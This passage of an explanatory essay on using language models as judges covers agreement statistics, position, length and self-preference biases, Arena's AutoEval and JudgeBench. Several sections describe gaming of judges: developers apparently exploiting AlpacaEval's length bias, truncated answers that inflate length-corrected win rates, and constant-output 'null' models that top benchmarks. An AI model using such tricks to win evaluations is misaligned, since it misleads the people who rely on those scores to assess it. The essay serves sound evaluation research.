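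Matching human agreement is therefore stronger evidence on tasks where people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges on a task where pairs of people reached an average κ of 0.80, and 27 of the models did as well as people, which is strong evidence for those 27. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two people labelling the same items reached a κ of only 0.17. The model judge agreed with the expert slightly better than another person did, but with human agreement so low, this is weak evidence. Pairs of models agreed with each other at about 0.6, so checking the models only against one another would have made the labels seem far more dependable than they were.

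GPT-4 and a human voter can disagree without either being wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators on texts from 14 studies, and found that models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people also disagreed with each other. If preference votes follow the same pattern, part of the gap between GPT-4's 66% agreement and full agreement comes from questions where either verdict is defensible.

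### Obvious winners and close contests

The six models in the MT-Bench study varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. When Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties, it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. With chance agreement at 50%, a rate of 70% corresponds to a κ of 0.40.

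An average agreement of 85% can hide much lower agreement on close comparisons. If half the comparisons are lopsided and judges agree on 98% of those, they could agree on only 72% of the close ones and still average 85%. A developer choosing between two versions of the same assistant will usually face close comparisons.

A judge can reach high agreement on a lopsided pair without reading the answers carefully. If people prefer GPT-4's answer to LLaMA's 95% of the time, a judge that always picks GPT-4 will agree with them 95% of the time. Its κ will be zero, because it would give the same verdict regardless of what the answers contained.

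Rankings of models have the same weakness. *Judging the Judges* (2024) measured how well different judges reproduced a ranking of models, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B both scored 0.98, and simple string matching scored 0.99. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, explains that adding more systems of widely different quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), 66 models judged one another, and the result correlated up to 97% with human judgements. This is good evidence that model judges can rank models of widely different quality, but much weaker evidence about which of the top two is better.

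Recent judges don't reliably reproduce human rankings of smaller groups of systems either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five model judges with human votes on 4,000 comparisons among nine systems. The two best judges each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters, two others differed on 6, and the worst differed on 15. A majority vote of all five judges differed on 4, which was worse than either of the two best judges alone. The median κ with individual votes was 0.22, far below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

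Individual votes are noisy, so a low κ doesn't necessarily mean that the judges were careless. Two low-cost models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the voters more than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet did, so more capable models evidently don't always match voters' choices more closely.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the best judge matched 74.2% of nearly 2,000 Arena votes that had a winner. A different model did best on each of the three sets of paired answers, so the best judge for one kind of comparison may not be the best for another. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because it tended to make the same mistakes each time. On one set, taking the majority of five verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

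### Consistent judges can be wrong

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 almost always agreed with itself, even though they sampled its verdicts with some randomness. This is evidence of reliability, but a judge that always picked the first answer would also be perfectly reliable, and its verdicts would contain no information about the answers.

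*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B was consistent as a judge but often wrong. When tests on MT-Bench were repeated, the model gave nearly identical verdicts, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Yet it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though it saw every pair in both orders. On pairs with a known correct answer, it chose correctly only 64.5% of the time.

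The study covered 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, while κ was 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, κ was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend treating κ as the main result.

Chance probably explains less than half of the gap between the raw agreement rates and the κ values. The raw rates leave out comparisons that people called ties, whereas the κ values appear to include them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, correcting an agreement rate of 85% for two-way chance would give a κ of about 0.70, a drop of 15 points. The remaining 19-point drop, to 0.51, probably reflects disagreement over ties. Both effects are good reasons to distrust a bare "85% agreement". A better formula can correct for chance, but handling ties requires deciding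 what a judge should do when neither answer is clearly better.

The ranking of the judges also depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with known correct answers. The full results therefore show a shift of 15 places, although the paper's summary gives the maximum as 14. But the MT-Bench ranking means little, because all 21 judges scored so close together that a tiny change in κ could move a judge several places.

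MT-Bench did not detect a large improvement in how well OpenAI's models recognize correct answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2024 and March 2026, scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, which measures that ability. Their agreement with the human voters on MT-Bench barely changed, with κ values of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46.

Even reliability statistics may describe the test material rather than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, yet a standard reliability coefficient was almost the same for the judge (0.522) as for the error-free key (0.523). In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from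 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge needs correct labels or a test with varied instructions.

Passing a sanity check doesn't establish validity either. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave two Qwen models 102 pairs of identical answers, and both models correctly called every pair a tie. When the answers differed, the models picked the intended one 82% and 87% of the time under neutral instructions, but 59% and 79% under stricter ones. In a larger test with the strict instructions, another Qwen model passed the overall threshold but picked the intended answer in only 58 of 154 cases about following precise instructions. Ties counted as misses, so a score below half isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but the overall average didn't show this weakness.

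### Pairs with a known right answer

Agreement with people can't show that a judge is right when the people are wrong. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) replaced human votes with answers that a program could check. They argue that a judge should first consider whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then which style people would like.

The researchers started with exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept those it got right only some of the time. From these they made 350 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. Because the same model wrote both responses, the judge could get little help from differences in style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and scored a point if it chose the correct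 response at least once and never chose the wrong one.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with simple instructions and 56.6% when it had to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as little better than random guessing. It is somewhat better than that, since a judge that tossed a coin each time would choose correctly in both orders only 25% of the time, though one with consistent preferences unrelated to correctness would score 50%. GPT-4o was still a poor judge of these pairs, and its agreement with voters on MT-Bench could not have been used to predict this.

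The test was also especially hard for GPT-4o because the researchers had selected questions on which it was unreliable. When they built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Judging was about as difficult as solving. GPT-4o scored 54.6% when it solved the problems itself, close to its score as a judge, though it was better at judging mathematics than solving it and worse at judging code than writing it.

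This creates a problem when the assistants are better than the judge. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and marks by its own answers. If an assistant gets those 80 right and 10 more, the judge will mark the extra 10 wrong, while a weaker assistant will get credit whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions with known answers, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

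Judges have since improved greatly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9% in a later version of Tan and colleagues' results. In tests by Norman and colleagues in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct response 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. Their scoring was easier because it used one verdict per pair, but GPT-4o reached only 66.7% under the same rule. The strongest judges can now spot nearly all the mistakes GPT-4o made on these questions in 2024. Spotting the mistakes of assistants as capable as themselves may be harder, as Claude's drop in accuracy on its own responses suggests.

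### AutoEval and the predictability of votes

The best evidence that a model can stand in for human voters comes from Arena. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before people have cast enough votes. AutoEval uses a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of votes to score responses so that the one people prefer usually scores higher.

To score a new assistant, AutoEval takes prompts and response pairs from the site and replaces one response in each pair with the new assistant's. The reward model scores both responses and converts the difference into the probability that a voter would prefer each one. AutoEval treats these probabilities as votes and combines them with human votes on other models to calculate the new assistant's Arena score.

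Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and comparing AutoEval's scores with human results for every model released after that date. The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.98. Across more than 40 test models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. The reward model also predicted human preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models acting as judges, although newer GPT and Gemini models were already available.

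This is much stronger evidence than the agreement studies of 2023. The models were new, the prompts came from real users, and the system had to predict results that people produced later. AutoEval is probably good enough for a developer who wants to know roughly where a new assistant will rank on Arena. It can't determine the order of top models whose scores are nearly tied, because human votes don't reliably separate models within 5 points of each other either. Arena also has to keep retraining the reward model as voters' preferences change.

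A reward model trained on votes learns whatever makes people vote as they do. Suppose that, when one answer is confident and wrong and the other is cautious and right, voters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time. A reward model that favours the wrong answer will predict 60% of those votes, while a judge that always picks the right answer will predict only 40%. Learning the voters' mistake would therefore raise AutoEval's correlation with the live rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the system had learned the voters' tastes and errors well enough to reproduce their ranking exactly.

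The reward model may predict votes better than GPT-5 and Gemini because it has learned which tone or level of detail users find helpful, which matters when both answers are correct. It may also have learned to reward qualities that make a wrong answer persuasive. Both would improve its predictions, so we can't tell from its accuracy which it has learned.

Finding out what the votes measure requires an outside standard, and Arena's researchers have used one. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* test reward models on both human preferences and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. About two weeks before introducing AutoEval, Arena launched a separate leaderboard that combines people's preferences with the factual accuracy of responses.

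## Biases in the verdicts of model judges

A reward model that learns from votes can pick up whatever sways the voters, and general-purpose judges such as GPT-4 have habits of their own. A habit is a bias if it makes the verdict depend on something that should not matter. Suppose z is the feature in question, for example that answer A comes first. Then

bias from z = P(A wins with z) − P(A wins without z)

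where the prompt and everything else about the two answers stay the same.

To call a judge's preference a bias, we have to decide what should matter. The order of two answers should never matter, because an ordinary user gets only one answer. Length is less clear. Someone who asks how a pension works may be right to prefer 600 words to 60, but someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol probably isn't. A judge's preference for plain prose over bullet points is legitimate if the assistant's users share it, but it is a bias if they don't or if it leads the judge to overlook mistakes.

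Position bias is easy to measure because evaluators can swap two answers without changing their text. The evidence on length bias and self-preference is harder to interpret, because doubling an answer's length or changing which model wrote it also changes other things about the answer.

### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They showed every pair to three judges in both orders.

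| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers renamed the assistants in the instructions, Claude favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%, so its bias towards the first answer seems to have been partly a bias towards the label "Assistant A".

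This test was hard because two answers from the same model are often equally good, so their order can easily decide the verdict. The result therefore doesn't show that order settled a third of GPT-4's verdicts on ordinary pairs.

In another 2024 paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues tested nine judges on more varied pairs from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-engineering benchmark. One version of GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on about 82% of pairs from each benchmark. Claude 3 Haiku did so on 57% of pairs from MT-Bench and only 23% from DevBench. When the researchers repeated comparisons without changing the order, 85 to 99% of a judge's verdicts matched its majority verdict, so few of the reversals were due to chance.

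Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when one answer was much better than the other. That is plausible, but part of the result follows from how they measured the quality gap. They counted a pair of contradictory verdicts as half a win for each answer, so inconsistent verdicts made the two answers look closer in quality.

By spring 2026 some judges had almost no overall preference for either position. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models weren't always less biased, since the gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and 4.5 for GPT-4o, from May 2024. Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning to make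 the judges comparable, so it might do better in normal use.

These are net figures. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on 15% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 15% would score zero, even though order decided 30% of its verdicts. The share of verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped measures the effect of order directly. For the median judge, it was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench questions. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder questions.

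### What swapping the answers can hide

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as ties, which doubles the number of calls to the judge. Choosing the order at random for each prompt requires only one call per pair. The bias then cancels on average over a large prompt set, though individual verdicts are still unreliable.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgements to the instructions. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer instructions made each call four times as expensive. The researchers were not sure that the more consistent verdicts were more accurate, and left the examples out of their main experiments.

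Swapping removes the advantage of a position without making the judge read the answers. Suppose a judge always picks whichever answer comes first. Over both orders each assistant wins exactly half the time, and the result looks like a close contest between two equally good models. If the judge does this on a fraction λ of pairs and judges the rest by content, the win rate after averaging is

observed win rate = (1 − λ) × w + λ × ½

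where w is the win rate on the pairs that it judges by content. With w at 70% and λ at 0.4, the observed rate is 62%. Giving half credit for conflicting verdicts produces the same number. Leaving those pairs out recovers the 70%, but only for the pairs on which the judge could make up its mind, and these are probably the easier ones.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that averaging over swapped labels can hide a model's bias towards one label. Instead of asking models to judge answers, they gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, each with two options, and swapped the labels on the options. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" in all 20 runs under each labelling. Averaging across the two labellings gave 50% for each option, the same as for a model with no preference between them.

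The results also varied with how the researchers accessed the model. Opus mostly gave the same letter under both labellings on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription command-line tool, 39% through the provider's programming interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would do so on about 34% by chance, so only the first figure is good evidence that Opus was choosing by letter. The effect may be larger or smaller when models judge answers, but the same calculation applies. Published win rates should be reported with the share of verdicts that flipped and the judge's settings.

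### Length bias and the AlpacaEval correction

To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then placed the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

GPT-4's good result didn't mean that length had stopped mattering. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ran several models with an instruction to be concise, with no special instruction, and with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible." These were the win rates in per cent, before and after their correction for length:

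| Instruction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, June 2023 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9 → 41.9 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 9.2 → 18.2 |
| None | 50.0 → 50.0 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 |
| Give detail | 64.3 → 51.6 | 23.2 → 33.8 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The GPT-4 Turbo column compares the model's answers with its own standard ones. One sentence in the prompt moved its win rate by 41 points. Claude 2.1 with the instruction to give detail had a much higher raw win rate than the June version of GPT-4 without it, but the two were level after the correction.

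Some of the 41 points may reflect real differences, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. But the developer had not changed the model's knowledge or abilities.

The correction is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a probability from several influences. For each prompt x, it predicts the judge's preference for model m over the opponent b as

P(m wins) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

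The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The θ terms represent each model's general strength. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off for large values, on the assumption that the thousandth extra word matters less than the hundredth. The last term accounts for differences in how hard the prompts are and in how well each model handles hard prompts.

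Dubois and colleagues fit these numbers to the judge's verdicts, then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts. Suppose that on one prompt the other terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then about 0.6, and setting it to zero lowers the predicted win probability from 55% to 40%.

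Correcting for length changed the AlpacaEval leaderboard a good deal. The open model Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, whose answers were about 80% longer than those of Claude 3 Opus, had led Claude by 33.2% to 29.0%. After the correction, Claude led by 40.4% to 29.7%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have exploited the length bias, since AlpacaEval was a convenient target.

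Correcting the scores for length bias raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, over 38 models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is decent evidence that the correction helped, although the improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The corrected scores could still have some length bias, since Arena's voters may like long answers too.

The regression also can't distinguish padding from substance. If a model's longer answers win because they cover an exception that the shorter ones omit, the regression may attribute the win to length and remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes evaluators want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That may be the wrong comparison for a pension question.

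Correcting for length also created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to short length. Adding a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

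By 2026, answer length seemed to matter much less. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They suggest that evaluators using standard pairwise instructions no longer need to treat length as a main concern.

The measurement does not fully support that advice, because a plain correlation mixes bias with quality. If the longer answers in the sample were worse, a preference for length and a fair assessment of quality could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero. Dubois and colleagues at least tried to separate the two. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions, and caution that others might give different results. Length bias has probably declined, but repeating the comparison of concise and detailed instructions with a current judge would be a better test, and a cheap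 one.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

The strongest available model is an obvious choice of judge, but it is often also one of the models being compared. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 sometimes preferred LIMA's answer to its own, but that doesn't establish whether it chose its own answers too often.

Zheng and colleagues compared model judges with people on MT-Bench. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude v1's was 25% higher when Claude v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers thought the data too limited to determine whether model judges prefer their own answers.

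A small comparison by Dubois and colleagues shows why such figures are hard to interpret. They ran AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, each time comparing models against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo judging and 45.5% when it judged itself, a gap of about 13 points. Mistral also gave the three other challengers higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, by an average of about 7 points, so perhaps 6 of the 13 points were specific to its own answers. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

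The best-known explanation for self-preference is that models recognize their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some success distinguishing their own text from that of people and other models. When the researchers fine-tuned models, self-preference increased in proportion to the models' ability to recognize their own text. After controlled experiments to rule out simple alternative explanations, they concluded that recognition helps cause the preference.

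A judge could favour its own answers without recognizing them. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* imagined asking one model a subjective multiple-choice question and having a second model mark the answer. If both are copies of the same model, they are more likely to share an opinion, so the marker is more likely to approve. The same would happen if a person answered the question and later marked their own answer.

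A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

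However, a strong model can easily reach a figure like that by always voting for itself. Suppose it is right and its opponent wrong in 96 cases out of 100, and the reverse is true in the other four. Its votes would then be 96% correct, but it would choose its own wrong answer in all four of the other cases. When the Qwen model's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

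Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge may not be favouring itself even when it prefers its own inferior answer. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Their control keeps the question and the better answer, but replaces the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

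Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 30.6% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers about 5 points more often, so this comparison showed no self-preference. The largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers, though it had made only 20 mistakes.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The paper's abstract gives 89.6% as the share that remained, but the detailed results support the 10.4% figure. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was often larger in the bigger models.

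One of the four studies was on self-recognition. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and other models' inferior summaries about 18 percentage points more often. On a second set of summaries, the difference was 23 points. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the two sets had only 59 and 104 cases. Still, the results don't support the idea that GPT-4 unfairly favoured its own summaries. They also don't refute the fine-tuning experiments, which tested what happens when a model becomes better at recognizing its own text.

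Whether the control removes too much depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A judge that is fooled equally easily by any model's mistakes gives itself no special advantage in a ranking, but it is still a bad judge. The 10.4% is the relevant figure for assessing fairness between models, while the whole effect is relevant to whether the winning answers are correct.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own answers over others of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers of 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a ten-point scale. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated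 answer when comparing two other models' answers.

The models did not consistently favour their own answers. Eight did, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

The equal grades are only approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini's grades for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. Three human experts who sorted answers by quality agreed with the method on 80% of pairs chosen to be difficult. This supports the method, but answers graded equal could still differ in quality.

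Another problem is that subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. When a judge compares two other models' answers, either one can be the designated answer, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a consistent verdict. Subtracting it therefore corrects only for inconsistent verdicts. If LongCat tends to choose long, structured answers and also writes them, the method will count that as self-preference.

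Llama 3.2 3B's score is close to zero, but this doesn't show that it judged fairly, because nearly all of its choices depended on position. It chose its own answer in 0.7% of pairs and the designated one in 0.7%. These figures imply that it gave the same verdict in both orders on fewer than 2% of the pairs.

On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If the 70% is a relative increase, a model whose answers people choose 40% of the time would choose them 68% of the time. But favouritism isn't the only thing that can produce a gap between models and people. A model may have the same tastes or make the same mistakes when judging an answer as it did when writing it, as in the forum example, and the voters may be wrong. Judges may also declare fewer ties than people, and so choose all answers more often, including their own.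 Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticize earlier studies for assuming that models and people distribute their ratings in the same way.

Arena's figure can therefore be right even if most of the effect isn't caused by the judge having written the answer. There is good evidence that some models show some preference for their own answers, particularly large models judging questions they got wrong, but poor evidence that this preference is strong in every judge. For someone ranking assistants, the cause of the bias matters less than its effect on the ranking, and the safest course is to use a judge that isn't one of the assistants being ranked.

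When that isn't possible, changing the judging procedure may help. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that the benefit was inconsistent, with some Qwen models favoring their own answers more. Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the most biased models, but it also means that a wrong answer can lose on accuracy and still win by four votes to one.

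### A reply that ignores the question

In 2024 another group of researchers, cited by Chen and colleagues, tested automatic benchmarks with "null" models, which give the same output whatever the prompt. These models' win rates were among the highest on the benchmarks.

A constant reply contains no information about the prompt, so any sound measure of how well an assistant answers questions would put it at or near the bottom. Its high score must come from how the judge processes the text. Even one such case shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee good answers, or even an attempt to answer.

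The judge's verdicts were still informative for ordinary assistants, whose developers were trying to build something useful. Among these models, AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena. But this correlation is little evidence that the verdicts are reliable for a model built to exploit the judge. Training a model to raise its win rate is a milder form of this exploitation, because the training will reinforce whatever gets the judge's preference, including tricks that nobody intended.

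Benchmark maintainers can enter a few empty replies, replies that are the same for every question, and answers to the wrong question, and check that they lose. This takes almost no time or money. It will catch known tricks, but a new one may still get through, as the truncated answers did when Dubois and colleagues corrected for length.

Judges can also fail to check the content of ordinary answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. In one elementary problem they describe, GPT-4 could find the solution by itself but accepted a mistake in the answers it was judging. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6, although it often copied mistakes from the answers into its own working. Having it solve the problem separately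 and including that solution in the instructions reduced them to 3. This method takes an extra call to the model for each question and helps only if the judge can solve the problem.

### Panels of judges

A panel of several models can reduce the influence of any one judge's biases. The evaluator takes a majority vote or an average, and can leave out any model whose own answer is being compared. Roytburg and colleagues used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was being evaluated, to decide which answer to an open-ended question was better. They warn that the panel may have had other biases.

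How much a panel helps depends on how alike its members' errors are. If each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. For averaged scores, the error variance of a panel of k judges is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

where σ² is the variance of one judge's errors and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by only about a third, while the number of calls is five times as high. A bias that all five share, such as a liking for confident explanations, doesn't shrink at all.

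Leaving contestants off the panel also gives different pairs of assistants different judges. A model may then gain or lose because a lenient or decisive judge was missing from its comparisons. Using the same outside judges for every pair avoids this.

A panel can also do worse than its best member, because a majority of poor judges can outvote a good one. In the comparison with human votes on nine systems, the majority of five judges did worse than the best single judge. An evaluator should test each judge on pairs with known answers before paying for all five.

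## What people prefer and what is correct or good for them

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's votes. A person may vote for an answer because they liked it, perhaps for its tone or because it was easy to follow, or because they believed it was correct. Someone reading two answers on a screen can report only what they like and believe, not whether following an answer would leave them better off, though readers of a leaderboard often assume that the votes show this too.

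### A question the voter can't check

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks whether they can take ibuprofen every day for a sore back. Assistant A says the combination is completely safe because one drug acts on blood vessels and the other on inflammation. Assistant B says an occasional dose is probably fine for most people, but daily ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, harm the kidneys. It suggests asking a pharmacist first.

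B is right, but the person was hoping for a yes, and A gave one with a reason that sounds like pharmacology. They will probably prefer A's answer and believe it. If it harms them, the harm may show up in a blood test months after the vote.

Suppose a share q of voters spot the mistake and vote for B, and the rest choose the confident answer with probability s. The wrong answer's win rate is then

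(1 − q) × s

Suppose answer A contains a mistake, and voters who spot it choose answer B. If 20% of voters spot the mistake and the others choose A three times out of four, A wins 60% of the votes. For B to win a majority, more than a third of voters would have to spot the mistake.

Votes can also be a poor measure of quality when voters aren't fooled. Someone who knows that a compliment on their poem is exaggerated may still prefer to hear it.

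### Confident answers hide errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much confident wording matters. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some runs a hidden instruction told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, and in others to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked the responses that contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses that each group marked as factually wrong:

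| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. When the model was instructed to be assertive, the researchers marked about eleven times as many responses wrong as the workers did.

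The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each row, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the workers and the researchers on assertive responses is much too large to be explained that way.

The workers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence per pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

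In another experiment, one group of workers marked errors in 900 responses and a separate group rated the responses' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, which also affects what votes can show about safety. Factual errors lowered them much less. The raters hadn't been looking for errors, so they may have missed them or not minded them much.

### What the imitation models mean for LIMA

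Soon after LIMA appeared, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) described models that had learned to sound like ChatGPT. These were open models with up to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like LIMA's 43%, this figure includes ties.

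The researchers then gave the models tests with answer keys. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 to 15 after the broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training didn't improve accuracy on MMLU or a programming test either.

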